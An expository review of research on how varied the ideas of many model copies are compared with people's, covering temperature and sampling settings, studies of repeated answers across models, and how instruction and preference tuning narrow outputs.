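People who propose ideas separately can repeat one another without knowing it. Kornish and Ulrich (2011), in *Opportunity Spaces in Innovation*, looked for repeats in five collections containing 1,368 ideas for innovations. They found some, but not many, even when the topic was narrow.

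Researchers can estimate how many ideas there are to find from how often ideas repeat, much as a biologist estimates the number of fish in a lake from how often the same fish turns up again. Kornish and Ulrich estimated that there were about 1,000 distinct ideas for the narrowest topic and more than 2,000 for the broader ones. If a topic had 1,000 ideas and people were equally likely to think of each, a thousand people with one idea apiece would find about 632 of them. Some ideas are more popular than others, so the actual number found would be lower.

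Kornish and Ulrich also found that ideas with more close matches in the pool tended to be more valuable, and that the most unusual ideas were generally not the best. The ideas that copies propose most often may therefore be fairly good. If so, nine hundred proposals for a clay jar would give the health charity a reason to test the jar first.

Working together can reduce what people produce. In *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea*, Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich compared groups that worked together throughout with groups whose members first worked alone and then met. They judged each group by its best ideas, since most organizations want a few great ideas more than a high average. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Group Dynamics May Be Killing Innovation* reports that the groups whose members began alone had more ideas and better ones on average. Their best ideas were also better.

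*Crowdsourcing vs. collaboration* quotes a passage in which Girotra and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting several reasons why people can have trouble producing ideas in a group. People can't explain their ideas while someone else is talking, they hold back ideas for fear of criticism, and some leave the work to others. Copies can all write at once, so they avoid at least the first problem. But unlike people who work alone before a meeting, copies with the same prompt don't bring different knowledge to it.

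### Asking one person twice

The closest human counterpart to running one model twice is asking one person the same question twice, because different people always differ in more than chance. Vul and Pashler (2008), in *Measuring the Crowd Within*, asked 428 people eight factual questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. They then unexpectedly asked for a second, different guess, either immediately (half the participants) or three weeks later (the other half).

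Vul and Pashler found that the average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone. A second guess made immediately improved accuracy about a tenth as much as another person's guess would have, and one made three weeks later improved it about a third as much. They took this as evidence that a person's guesses are samples from a range of possible answers in the mind, which is a fair description of how a language model answers.

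These fractions correspond to a high correlation between the errors in one person's guesses. Averaging two guesses whose errors have a correlation of r reduces the expected squared error by a fraction (1 − r)/2. If different people's errors were uncorrelated, a tenth of the benefit would mean an r of 0.9, and a third would mean about 0.67. Even an unlimited number of guesses from one person would then be worth at most the guesses of 1.1 people in the first case and 1.5 in the second, by the formula for effective sample size.

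Van Dolder and van den Assem (2018) tested the same idea on a much larger scale in *The wisdom of the inner crowd in three large natural experiments*. They analyzed 1.2 million guesses from three competitions in which visitors to a casino chain could win money by estimating the number of objects in a container, and many people entered more than once. Averaging one person's guesses improved accuracy, and more so when time had passed between them. But averaging many guesses from one person was barely better than averaging two guesses from different people.

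A copy that starts with an empty context resembles a person who has forgotten their first guess, so copies may be more like the participants who waited three weeks before guessing again. But those participants also had new experiences while they waited, and a copy has none. Both studies concern averages of numerical estimates, where repeated attempts help less than they do in a search for one good idea, so we can't use either study to calculate how many copies are equivalent to one inventor.

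### How AI is changing the human benchmark

Human inventors may be less independent in future because they increasingly use the same models. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) had some people write very short stories unaided, while others could first get story ideas from OpenAI's language model GPT-4. Readers rated the stories by people with access to the model's ideas as more creative on average, but those stories were also more similar to one another. Deng and colleagues call this kind of result a tragedy of the commons, in which each user gains while the variety available to everyone shrinks.

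Science shows signs of narrowing too. In a study published in *Nature*, Hao and colleagues (2026) analyzed 41.3 million research papers. According to a summary of the study in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations. But AI adoption was associated with a 4.63% reduction in the range of topics scientists studied and a 22% reduction in their engagement with one another's work.

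These figures cover many kinds of AI tools, including machine-learning methods much older than today's language models. Bisht and colleagues attribute the narrowing mainly to scientists choosing problems that suit these tools, which work best where there is plenty of data and success is easy to measure. The short stories, by contrast, became more alike because many writers drew their ideas from one model. A scientist who asks a language model which experiment to run next could be affected in both ways.

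## Repeated sampling and temperature

The simplest way to get different answers from a thousand copies is to give them all the same prompt and rely on random sampling. The variety of their proposals then depends on how the model spreads probability over ideas, and the temperature setting changes that spread without retraining or a new prompt.

### The temperature formula

A model's probabilities for the next token start out as scores, which a formula called the softmax converts. If token i has the score zᵢ and the temperature is T, its probability is

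pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / (e^(z₁/T) + e^(z₂/T) + …),

where the denominator adds up the same expression for every token in the vocabulary.

Suppose there are only three tokens, with scores of 5, 3 and 1. At T = 1, the values of e⁵, e³ and e¹ are about 148.4, 20.1 and 2.7, which add up to 171.2. The first token's probability is therefore 148.4/171.2, or 86.7%. At T = 0.5, dividing by the temperature turns the scores into 10, 6 and 2, and the first token becomes almost certain. At T = 2, the scores become 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5, and the probabilities are more even.

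| Temperature | Token with score 5 | Token with score 3 | Token with score 1 | Effective number of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98.2% | 1.8% | 0.03% | 1.1 |
| 1 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% | 1.6 |
| 2 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% | 2.3 |

The last column is calculated in the same way as the effective number of ideas.

The odds between two tokens depend only on the difference between their scores, divided by the temperature, T. If the first token's score is higher by 2, it is 7.4 times as likely as the second at T = 1. Doubling the temperature takes the square root of these odds, giving 2.7 to 1, and halving it squares them, giving about 55 to 1. As T approaches zero, every copy picks the top token every time. As T grows without limit, all tokens become equally likely. The ranking of the tokens is the same at every temperature, so raising the temperature only makes copies pick low-ranked tokens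 more often.

### Why different words often express the same idea

Suppose each copy writes a proposal of about 100 tokens for keeping vaccines cold. Only a few of those tokens determine the main idea. Once a copy has written "evaporative", the model gives high probabilities to tokens about clay jars, wet sand and shade, and very low ones to tokens about salts that melt. The later tokens mostly affect the wording and order, such as whether the jar is "porous" or "unglazed" and whether the sand or the cloth comes first. If 20 of these tokens each have two suitable options, there are more than a million ways to write the same proposal, so a thousand copies could all describe a clay jar in different words.

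Early choices have a similar effect on a whole list of ideas. In their experiment on fitness products, Deng and colleagues asked people and copies of OpenAI's model GPT-4o for ten ideas each, one at a time, with the earlier ideas in view. An early idea for a smart device that tracks progress can lead to several more devices with sensors and tracking. To measure this, Deng and colleagues assigned each idea three of 28 categories, one for the area of fitness, one for the psychological need and one for the form of the product. Each idea could add as many as three new categories to the list, but on average it added about one, for both people and copies.

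A copy got stuck about as much as a person did, but the copies' first ideas were more alike. The first ideas of ten people covered 14.3 categories on average, while those of ten copies covered 8.7. For ten copies of a newer model, gpt-5.6-sol, the average was 4.2. A single idea covers three categories, so the ten copies of the newer model all started with nearly the same kind of product.

A higher temperature makes unusual first choices more common. Suppose that at the token that determines the idea, the clay jar has a probability of 90% and ten other ideas have 1% each at a temperature of 1. The clay jar's probability falls to 67% at a temperature of 1.5 and to 49% at 2. But the same setting applies to every later token, and most of those need no extra randomness.

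In the middle of a sentence, ten suitable tokens might share nearly all of the probability equally, while 100,000 unsuitable ones share the remaining 0.001%. Each unsuitable token is very unlikely, but there are so many that their total share rises to 1% at a temperature of 1.5 and 24% at a temperature of 2. A proposal of 100 tokens would then contain about one unsuitable token at 1.5 and 24 at 2. A temperature high enough to reduce the clay jar's share to half would therefore make the proposals unreadable.

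Two common settings limit this damage. Top-p keeps the most likely tokens, adding them in order of probability until their total reaches p. In the three-token example at T = 1, a top-p of 0.9 would keep the first two tokens and drop the third. Min-p drops every token whose probability is below a chosen fraction of the top token's. With a fraction of 0.1 and a temperature of 2, it would remove all 100,000 unsuitable tokens from the example above.

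But min-p removes unusual ideas along with the nonsense. If the software applies the temperature first, those settings remove every token that was originally less than a hundredth as likely as the top one. An idea that begins with such a token would never appear, however many copies the user ran.

### Fifty answers to the same request

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested how much a model repeats itself, using 100 open-ended requests based on real conversations with chatbots, such as requests for a metaphor about time or a motto for a social media page about success. The paper covers more than 70 models and describes 25 in detail. Each model answered each request 50 times, at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9.

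For each model and request, Jiang and colleagues calculated the average similarity between the embeddings of the 50 answers. It exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases and 0.9 in about 44%. They then tried a temperature of 2 with a min-p of 0.1, which should remove most of the nonsense that makes such a high temperature unusable. The answers became less alike, but similarity still exceeded 0.8 in 61.2% of cases and 0.7 in 81%. (The text describes these two figures as shares of response pairs, but the accompanying chart, like the 79% figure, shows the average for each request.) The need to keep the temperature low enough for coherent text is therefore not the only thing that keeps answers alike. Preference tuning may also contribute, by leaving little probability on the alternatives for temperature to redistribute.

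It is less clear how much these similarities reflect shared ideas. For comparison, Jiang and colleagues report that answers to different requests have a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2. But two answers to the same request share a subject, and usually a length and tone, even if their ideas have nothing in common.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) makes a better comparison, using pairs of answers from 43 of the original models that met the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was between 0.70 and 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8, depending on how Schaeffer and colleagues grouped the ideas. Jiang and colleagues' figure of 61.2% is two to three times as high, so there is real repetition, but much less than the comparison with unrelated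 requests suggests. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* says that the unrelated pairs only illustrate the scale of the measure.

Labeling the ideas directly avoids the problems with embeddings. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and had a language model label what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers. Among the 617 answers that gave only one metaphor, the effective number of metaphors was 1.86. As in the clay jar example, the wording varied from answer to answer while the idea mostly stayed the same.

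The answers about time were unusually alike, though. Schaeffer and colleagues also tried eleven other subjects, including love, silence and the Internet. Averaged over all twelve, the most common idea accounted for 48% of the answers that the labeling model could classify, and the effective number of ideas was only 3.3, even though 15 models answered 50 times each.

People might not do better on this task. They have compared time to a river since antiquity, and a thousand human writers could well favor that comparison too. Neither study has a human sample that could settle this. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect a small one online, but suspected that language models had written most of the answers.

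They also question how much can be concluded from the min-p test. The developers of min-p had asked people to judge its output, and a reanalysis of those judgments found no advantage over ordinary sampling in diversity or quality. If min-p doesn't increase variety, its failure here is little evidence against other ways of changing how a finished model is used. Schaeffer and colleagues found, for example, that rewording the prompt spread the embeddings out considerably. An early version of *Artificial Hivemind* had concluded that the solution must come from training, and the current version calls training one part of a broader approach.

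### Temperature and product ideas

Two studies of product ideas tested the effect of temperature alone and included people for comparison. Deng and colleagues compared 990 fitness ideas from 99 people with 990 from 99 separate sessions of GPT-4o. They counted how many of the 810 possible combinations of fitness area, psychological need and product form appeared. The model's ideas covered 89 combinations at a temperature of 1 and 97 at 1.5. The people's ideas covered 209, so the higher temperature closed about 7% of the gap.

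At a temperature of 2, the output was often too garbled to categorize. This fits the example above, in which proposals are still mostly readable at 1.5 but unreadable at 2. Users can't try this with gpt-5.6-sol, because it has no temperature setting.

In the other study, *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues used the task of inventing products for college students that would cost less than $50. They measured diversity as 1 minus the average similarity of the ideas' embeddings. They ran GPT-4o at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1, and diversity rose from 0.618 at 0 to 0.679 at 1. Students' ideas scored 0.773. Above 1 the output often became nonsensical, so the temperature could not usefully go much higher.

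At a temperature of 0 there is almost no randomness, so most of the variety that Terwiesch and colleagues measured must have another source. It probably arose because GPT-4o wrote its ideas in batches of 100, with the earlier ideas in its context, and could avoid repeating them. In another test, they started a fresh session for every idea, and diversity fell to 0.452. Those sessions are the closest match to copies that work separately on one problem. A hundred such copies would produce less varied ideas than one copy that wrote a list of a hundred, even if that one copy ran at a temperature of 0.

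Both studies find that chance adds something, but not nearly enough to match people. They disagree on how far to trust embeddings. Deng and colleagues report that the gap between people and GPT-4o looks two to three times as large with embeddings as with categories, relative to the spread in the data. To even out differences in style, Terwiesch and colleagues had a model rephrase all the ideas, and between 80% and 90% of the gap between the students and an earlier model, GPT-4, remained. Style seems to explain some of the gap, but it does not explain all of it in either study.

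The choice of model affected the score more than the temperature did. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.756, close to the students. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.495 because a disproportionate number of its ideas were desk organizers. Giving the copies different personas also had a far larger effect than raising the temperature.

Drawing more samples brought the pool of GPT-4o ideas closer to the students' ideas. As the pool grew from 100 to 1,000 ideas, the average distance between a student's idea and the nearest idea in the pool fell about 12%, from 0.546 to 0.478, with no sign of leveling off. For the student idea that was hardest to match, the distance fell only about 7%, from 0.762 to 0.711.

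The ideas that the model missed were not usually the best ones. Potential customers rated how likely they would be to buy each product, and they gave lower ratings to student ideas that were further from anything the model had proposed. GPT-4's ideas were seven times as likely as the students' to rank in the top tenth. For a company that wants a product to sell next year, a narrow pool of strong ideas may be better than a wide one. But such ratings would miss ideas whose value becomes clear only later, which Clancy considers most at risk of going undiscovered.

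### Ten models instead of one

If copies repeat one another because they have the same weights, different models should repeat one another much less. Bisht and colleagues tested this with 12 models from four companies. They gave each model the full text of 50 papers in materials science and 52 in biology, and asked for one new hypothesis that went beyond each paper's findings. They had each model answer ten times per paper and calculated the Vendi score for sets of ten hypotheses about the same paper.

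In materials science, ten hypotheses from one model were on average as varied as 2.9 completely different ones, compared with 3.6 for ten hypotheses from ten models. In biology, the number rose from 2.6 with one model to 3.1 with ten. This small gain may come partly from differences in style, since the models' average answer length in materials science ranged from about 300 to 640 characters.

The theoretical maximum for these scores is ten, but hypotheses in one field always resemble one another to some extent. Bisht and colleagues showed this by also scoring ten hypotheses about ten different papers, which got 6.5 in materials science and 7.4 in biology. By that standard, ten models reached a little over half of the realistic range in materials science and about two-fifths in biology.

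The task may also have narrowed the answers. The prompt required each hypothesis to build on a gap or open question identified in the paper, and a paper may name only a few. Ten human experts given the same instruction might pick the same gaps, but the experiment had no human group to test this. It does show that identical weights account for only a small part of the repetition on this task. Different models learn from much of the same text and go through similar training, which may matter more.

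Jiang and colleagues also compared different models' answers to everyday requests. The average similarity between two models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Schaeffer and colleagues found a similarity near the low end of that range for answers with different ideas, so the low end is not evidence of convergence. The high end is better evidence, as are some of the examples. Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba wrote exactly the same motto for the page about success, and models from two unrelated companies used several of the same phrases to advertise a phone case.

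In a study by Terwiesch and colleagues, mixing product ideas from four companies' models in equal parts raised diversity by less than 0.01 over the best single model. The mixture scored 0.763, which is not significantly different from the students' 0.773, but three of the four models scored between 0.752 and 0.756 by themselves. Most of the variety came from picking models whose ideas were already varied.

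### Research ideas and published papers

*AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (Tang and Yang, 2026) is by far the largest of these comparisons. It studies research agents, which are programs that repeatedly prompt a model to search the literature, propose an idea, criticize it and revise it. Tang and Yang ran four such agents and a simple single prompt, each with five models. Each run started with the titles and abstracts of five related papers and produced one research idea. They collected 219,655 valid ideas in 155 research areas, from pancreatic cancer to offshore wind power.

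Tang and Yang measured breadth as the average distance between the embeddings of ideas in the same research area. The average was 0.554 for the agents' ideas, 7.5% lower than the 0.599 for published papers. The agents' ideas were narrower in 11 of 12 scientific fields. In mathematics they were broader by 0.008, a difference Tang and Yang do not mark as statistically significant.

Telling the agents to be original didn't close the gap. One of the programs, Agent Laboratory, prompts for ideas "unlike anything seen before", and its ideas had the lowest breadth, at 0.541. Comparing ideas from different models rather than from the same one raised the breadth to 0.570, which closed about a third of the gap with published papers. This agrees with the modest gain Bisht and colleagues found from using ten models.

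Tang and Yang took two steps to make the comparison between such ideas and published papers fairer. They matched the number of papers to the number of ideas, and they used one language model to extract the research question and method from every paper and every idea. They computed embeddings only from those extracts, so differences in length and style should matter less than they do in most studies of this kind.

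Shared source papers explain little of the 0.045 gap in average distance. The agents generated about 20 ideas from each set of five papers, and ideas with the same starting point are bound to be alike. But each research area had about 74 sets on average, so only around 1% of the pairs of ideas within an area came from the same set. Even if the two ideas in each of those pairs had been identical, the average distance would have fallen by less than 0.01.

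A more serious problem is that the published papers in the comparison are the same ones the agents started from. An idea that draws on five papers tends to fall somewhere between them, so a collection of such ideas is less spread out than the papers themselves, just as the average heights of groups of five people vary less than the heights of individuals. The effect is limited because the papers in each set are already close to one another. Still, researchers who had to base each idea on five given abstracts would probably produce a narrower collection than the existing literature. The people who wrote that literature chose their own reading and often had years of experience in the field.

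Publication also filters ideas. A paper that repeats an earlier one is hard to publish, so authors and reviewers have removed many duplicates from the literature, whereas Tang and Yang kept every complete idea, which was 94% of the runs. Publication could also make the literature less varied, since strange ideas that fail rarely appear in print.

Tang and Yang also compared the agents' ideas with later papers that cited at least one of the five starting papers. The average distance from the center of the starting set was 0.410 for the later papers and 0.322 for the agents' ideas. This comparison favors people too, because a paper can cite one of the five in passing while studying something else. Only 10.5% of the agents' ideas raised a research question that was absent from the starting papers, whereas 90.4% introduced a new method. It isn't surprising that the agents kept to the papers'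 questions, since the prompts presented the five papers as the basis for the idea.

Four of the five models were also fairly small, with between 8 and 35 billion weights. The one piece of evidence on larger models suggests that their ideas would not have been broader. Tang and Yang ran OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on a sample of the papers from 2022, and its ideas had a breadth of 0.518, compared with 0.585 for the published papers.

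The agents' ideas were narrower than the literature, but the 7.5% gap probably overstates how much narrower they were than what people would propose from the same material. A fairer test would ask researchers for one idea each from the same five abstracts. Deng and colleagues gave people and copies the same task, so their result is stronger evidence that people's ideas are more varied, although it concerns fitness products, not science.

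## How training on human preferences narrows answers

Temperature can only spread out the probabilities a model learned in training, and preference tuning is one of the stages that set them. Developers usually show raters two answers to the same request and ask which is better. They use many such choices to fit a reward, a score that predicts which answers raters will like. They then train the model to give answers with high rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular shortcut, aims for the same result without a separate reward score.

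### From rewards to probabilities

For a given prompt, let p(y) be the starting model's probability of writing answer y, q(y) the tuned model's probability and r(y) the reward. Tuning tries to maximize

the sum over all answers of q(y) × [r(y) − β ln(q(y)/p(y))].

The first part of the sum is the average reward. The rest is the penalty, which is zero if q equals p and grows as they become more different. The number β sets how heavy the penalty is.

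At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another gains nothing. This is only possible if r(y) − β ln(q(y)/p(y)) has the same value for every answer, and rearranging gives

q(y) = p(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Ideal tuning doesn't change the relative odds of two answers with equal rewards. If the reward measured only quality, tuning would therefore make bad answers rare without changing the relative odds of equally good ones. But when β is small, even a slight difference in reward has a large effect. Deng and colleagues also point out that developers pool the choices of many raters, who may disagree.

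Suppose 60% of raters prefer a clay jar to a box of melting salts. In the standard model of such choices, the difference in reward is the logarithm of the odds, ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If β is 0.1, tuning multiplies the odds of the jar over the salts by e^(0.41/0.1), or about 58. A model that proposed the two equally often before tuning would propose the jar 98% of the time afterward, even though 40% of raters preferred the salts.

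### Raters' liking for familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters also favor typical text, which they define as text that a base model gives a high probability. Psychologists have long found that people tend to like what they have met before, and that they judge text to be truer and better if it is easy to read. Zhang and colleagues therefore split the reward into the answer's real quality, u(y), and a bonus for typicality, α ln p(y), where α is the strength of the raters' liking. Since e^(α ln p(y)/β) is the same as p(y)^(α/β), the formula becomes

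q(y) = p(y)^γ × e^(u(y)/β) / Z, with γ = 1 + α/β.

Among equally good answers, tuning raises each answer's original probability to the power γ and rescales the results. If α is positive, γ is above 1, so common answers become more likely and rare ones less likely.

If the starting model proposes three equally good designs for a vaccine cooler with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and γ is 3, the cubes of those probabilities are 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008. Dividing each cube by their sum, 0.16, gives new probabilities of about 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. The effective number of ideas falls from 2.8 to 1.9, and the third design's probability falls from 0.2 to 0.05 even though it is as good as the first.

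To test whether raters prefer typical text, Zhang and colleagues compared 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a public set of ratings. Both answers in a pair responded to the same prompt and had the same rating for correctness. When one answer was more typical by one standard deviation, its odds of being rated more helpful were 1.42 to 1.47 times as high, depending on the base model used to measure typicality. That raises an even chance to about 59%. In four other datasets, raters preferred the more typical answer 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. Those datasets are weaker evidence because most have no separate rating for correctness, and the rater in one of them was GPT-4. Even in HelpSteer, typical answers may be clearer and therefore actually more helpful.

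The size of the effect is also uncertain. Zhang and colleagues estimated α at 0.57 and 0.65 with the two base models, but they used the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the total for the whole answer. For an answer of 100 tokens, 0.57 on the average is equivalent to 0.0057 on the total. With a β of 0.1, γ would be about 1.06, which would hardly change the shares of the three coolers. The ratings are good evidence that raters lean toward typical text, but they don't establish that this causes most of the narrowing.

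### Base models and tuned models

Reports of the narrowing predate this explanation. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2022 forum post, *Mysteries of mode collapse*. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2023 experiment in which Kirk and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on preferences made a model's summaries less varied than instruction tuning alone did.

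West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with four tuned versions. They asked each for a random whole number from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 valid answers. The base model's answers were fairly evenly spread, with a slight excess of sevens. The tuned models gave seven far more often, and Meta's own tuned version gave it most of the time. The answer that was already the most common gained the most, as the formula predicts if γ is above 1.

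The models also played hide-and-seek against a program that could read each model's probabilities and always searched the most likely spot. A player who hid at random would win about 86% of rounds. Among the larger models, the base model won 75.5%, a version with only instruction tuning won 53.1%, and one with preference tuning by DPO won 34.9%.

The third test used four-line poems on everyday subjects. People compared pairs of poems by the base model and two tuned models, and judged originality, pleasantness and overall preference separately. The base model wrote the poem judged most original in all four contests, but never the one judged most pleasant. Overall preference correlated at 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality. These figures are rough because each contest had only 15 poems, but they suggest that training on preferences does little to reward originality.

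Some of this narrowing comes from instruction tuning, before preference tuning begins. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared versions of Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from every stage of training. They drew 16 answers to each prompt in 15 kinds of task, and measured variety as the average distance between the answers' embeddings. In the line of models trained to reason at length, instruction tuning removed 62% of the base model's variety and preference tuning only another 4 percentage points. In the line trained to answer directly, instruction tuning removed 38% and preference tuning another 23 points.

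Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the examples used for instruction tuning. The reasoning line was trained on text written by just two other models, while the other line was also trained on a broader mix. Both lines kept little more than a third of the base model's variety. For stories, the Vendi score of 16 answers fell from 6.9 to about 2.6, even though the wording became more varied.

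The Tulu 3 models, which are tuned versions of Llama 3.1, show a similar pattern. Zhang and colleagues asked them to continue poems and scored the results for variety. The base model scored 45.4%, the instruction-tuned version 20.8%, and the version that also had preference tuning 10.8%. Instruction tuning lowered the score more, but preference tuning then cut the remaining score by about half.

Instruction tuning doesn't have to narrow a model's answers. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), models can be more or less varied than their target, depending on the model and the data, and training on examples can bring them closer to the target in both cases. Yun, An and colleagues (2025) suggest in *The Price of Format* that current prompting conventions may also suppress variety. West and Potts prompted their tuned models in a chat format and their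 base model in plain text, so some of the difference they found could come from the format.

### Stories by people and by models

Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, compared ten models with human writers. They took 44 prompts from a Reddit forum for amateur fiction, each with two stories by people. They chose stories posted within 15 minutes of each other to make sure that neither writer had copied the other. Each model also wrote two stories for every prompt.

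They measured similarity by taking one story as a reference and judging which of two others had the more similar narrative. People judged 100 comparisons. For the rest, a program broke each story into themes, actions and outcomes and compared their embeddings. Its choices matched the human judgments 82% of the time.

When a model wrote the reference story, another story by the same model was usually closer to it than a story from another source. This happened in roughly 80% to 90% of comparisons for all but one of the seven larger models. When a person wrote the reference, the other human story was closer only 30.8% of the time, so a person's story usually had more in common with a model's story than with another person's. Thennal D K and Hatzel attribute this to models converging on a generic story. Such a story would be closer to most human stories than those stories are to one another.

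The ten models included three stages of a small Olmo 3 model. The version with only instruction tuning repeated itself least of all ten, at 62.6%. After preference tuning, its stories became more alike and closely resembled those from the final version, which also had reinforcement learning. These versions belong to the same line of direct-answer models in which Karouzos and colleagues found a large loss of variety from preference tuning. Thennal D K and Hatzel had to leave out the base model because its stories were incoherent, so they couldn't measure how much variety instruction tuning had already removed.

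### Why temperature does not undo the narrowing

If tuning raises the probabilities of answers to a power, sampling whole answers at the right higher temperature would undo the change. For example, a temperature of 3 takes the cube roots of 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05 and rescales them, which restores the original 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. But real software applies temperature to one token at a time, which gives a different result.

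Suppose a base model proposes two ideas equally often. It always words the first idea the same way, but it has 100 equally likely wordings for the second, each with a probability of 0.5%. If tuning squares the probabilities of whole answers, the first idea gets a weight of 0.5² = 0.25 and the second gets 100 × 0.005² = 0.0025. The odds go from even to 100 to 1 in favor of the first idea, because squaring reduces the share of an idea whose probability is divided among many wordings. If the first token settles which idea the answer will contain, sampling at a temperature of 2 only brings the odds back to 10 to 1. The second idea then appears in 9% of answers, down from half.

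A higher temperature also weakens the effect of tuning on quality. It brings back bad answers that training had rightly made rare.

In the random-number task, West and Potts raised the temperature of the smaller tuned models, to as much as 3, until the next token was at least as unpredictable as the base model's. The numbers were still less evenly spread than the base model's, and they conclude that much of the extra randomness went to tokens that weren't valid answers.

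Thennal D K and Hatzel tested 20 combinations of temperature and top-p on the three stages of Olmo 3, using a simpler automatic judge. For the version with only instruction tuning, raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1 lowered self-similarity from 99.2% to 76.9%. Raising it had little effect on the two later versions, and changing top-p had no consistent effect on any of the three. They tried no temperature above 1, a common default, so higher settings might still lower self-similarity.

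### Asking for several answers at once

Some of the variety missing from a tuned model's answers remains in its weights. Zhang and colleagues recovered part of it by changing the prompt, a method they call Verbalized Sampling. For example, the prompt asks for five jokes about coffee, each with its probability, instead of one joke. They reason that a tuned model tends to give the most typical reply to any request, so it gives the most typical joke when asked for one, but a set of different jokes when asked for five with probabilities.

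In one test, they asked for a story beginning "Without a goodbye". When they asked for one story at a time, three of the results were about a woman named Elara who vanishes and leaves her side of the bed cold. With the new prompt, one story was about an email from a friend moving to Patagonia, another about the last star going out, and a third about a DJ who collapses mid-song.

Researchers compared methods on 100 prompts each for poems, stories and jokes, collecting 30 answers per prompt. Verbalized Sampling produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as asking for one answer at a time, and larger models gained more than small ones. With the fully preference-tuned Tulu model, it raised the variety score for poems from 10.8% to about 30%, closing more than half of the gap to the base model's 45.4%. Some versions of the method lowered quality slightly, mostly in smaller models.

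It is less clear that the probabilities cause the improvement. Human judges rated how varied each pair of answers was on a scale from 1 to 4. The table also includes a plain request for a list of five.

| Task | One answer at a time | A list of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, the list alone produced nearly all of the gain. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that Verbalized Sampling did about as well as, or worse than, a plain request for all the answers in one list. In one comparison using GPT-4o, 100 answers from the plain list covered 92.8% of the possible answers to simple questions, compared with 87.2% for 100 answers with probabilities. West and Potts saw a similar effect when they asked tuned models for ten random numbers in a row. The models'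 choices became much more even, largely because the models avoided repeating a number.

Asking for a list helps a single copy avoid repeating its own ideas, but it does not stop two of a user's thousand copies from writing the same list. The scores for poems, stories and jokes can't rule that out, because each set of 30 answers came from six separate requests for five answers. If all six had produced the same five jokes, only 17% of the pairs in the set would be duplicates, so the average distance between answers would still look high. A better test is a question such as "Name a US state", where researchers can count the different answers. On 40 questions of this kind, Verbalized Sampling produced more of the valid answers than the other methods, but each request asked for 20 answers at once.

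Asking for something different doesn't always work, either. Thennal D K and Hatzel had models take turns writing stories, showing each model all the earlier models' stories and telling it to be as different from them as possible. Each model repeated itself less, but the models' stories were still much closer to one another than to the human ones. Because the judge only picks the closer of two stories, this test could understate an increase in variety that all the models shared.

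Karouzos and colleagues stopped the reasoning models from writing out their reasoning before they answered. This lowered accuracy on hard tasks and hardly changed the variety of the answers. They conclude that users can't restore the lost variety by changing how they run a finished model, but their experiment supports a narrower claim, because they did not try asking the models for lists.

### Variety among good answers

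Some of the variety that tuning removes is worthless. A base model asked for a vaccine cooler design might continue with a list of further questions or an advertisement for ice cream, and a diversity measure based on embeddings would count these as variety. Shypula and colleagues argue that a useful measure should count only differences between answers of adequate quality.

Shypula and colleagues gave each model 108 open-ended programming tasks. Each task described a kind of input, such as a list of sets of four numbers, and asked for any function that could process it. Each model wrote 32 programs per task. The researchers ran the programs and treated two working programs as the same if they gave the same output on every test input. A pair scored zero for diversity if the two programs were the same by this test or if both were broken, however different their code looked.

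By this measure, preference-tuned models were more varied than base models and models with only instruction tuning. The same was true of stories when the score combined a language model's ratings of quality and difference. Among working programs alone, the preference-tuned models had more duplicates than the instruction-tuned ones, but they scored higher overall because many more of their programs worked.

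Whether that advantage lasts depends on the number of copies. Suppose a base model proposes a workable cooler 20% of the time, and its workable proposals are spread evenly over 200 designs. Suppose a tuned model does so 90% of the time, with its workable proposals spread evenly over 20 designs.

| Number of copies | Different workable designs from the base model | Different workable designs from the tuned model |
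|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 7 |
| 100 | 19 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 126 | 20 |

With ten copies, the tuned model is much better. The base model overtakes it at a little over 100 copies, and at 1,000 the base model has found six times as many designs as the tuned one, provided someone can pick out the workable ones from 800 failures. These figures are invented, and a real base model may overtake its tuned version much later or not at all. But 32 programs per task are too few to tell what would happen with thousands.

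The standard of quality is also low for programs and may be wrong for inventions. A program passed if it ran without errors and returned something, whether or not it was useful or new. Another language model judged the stories, and it may be biased toward familiar ideas, as raters are, and so underrate unusual ones.

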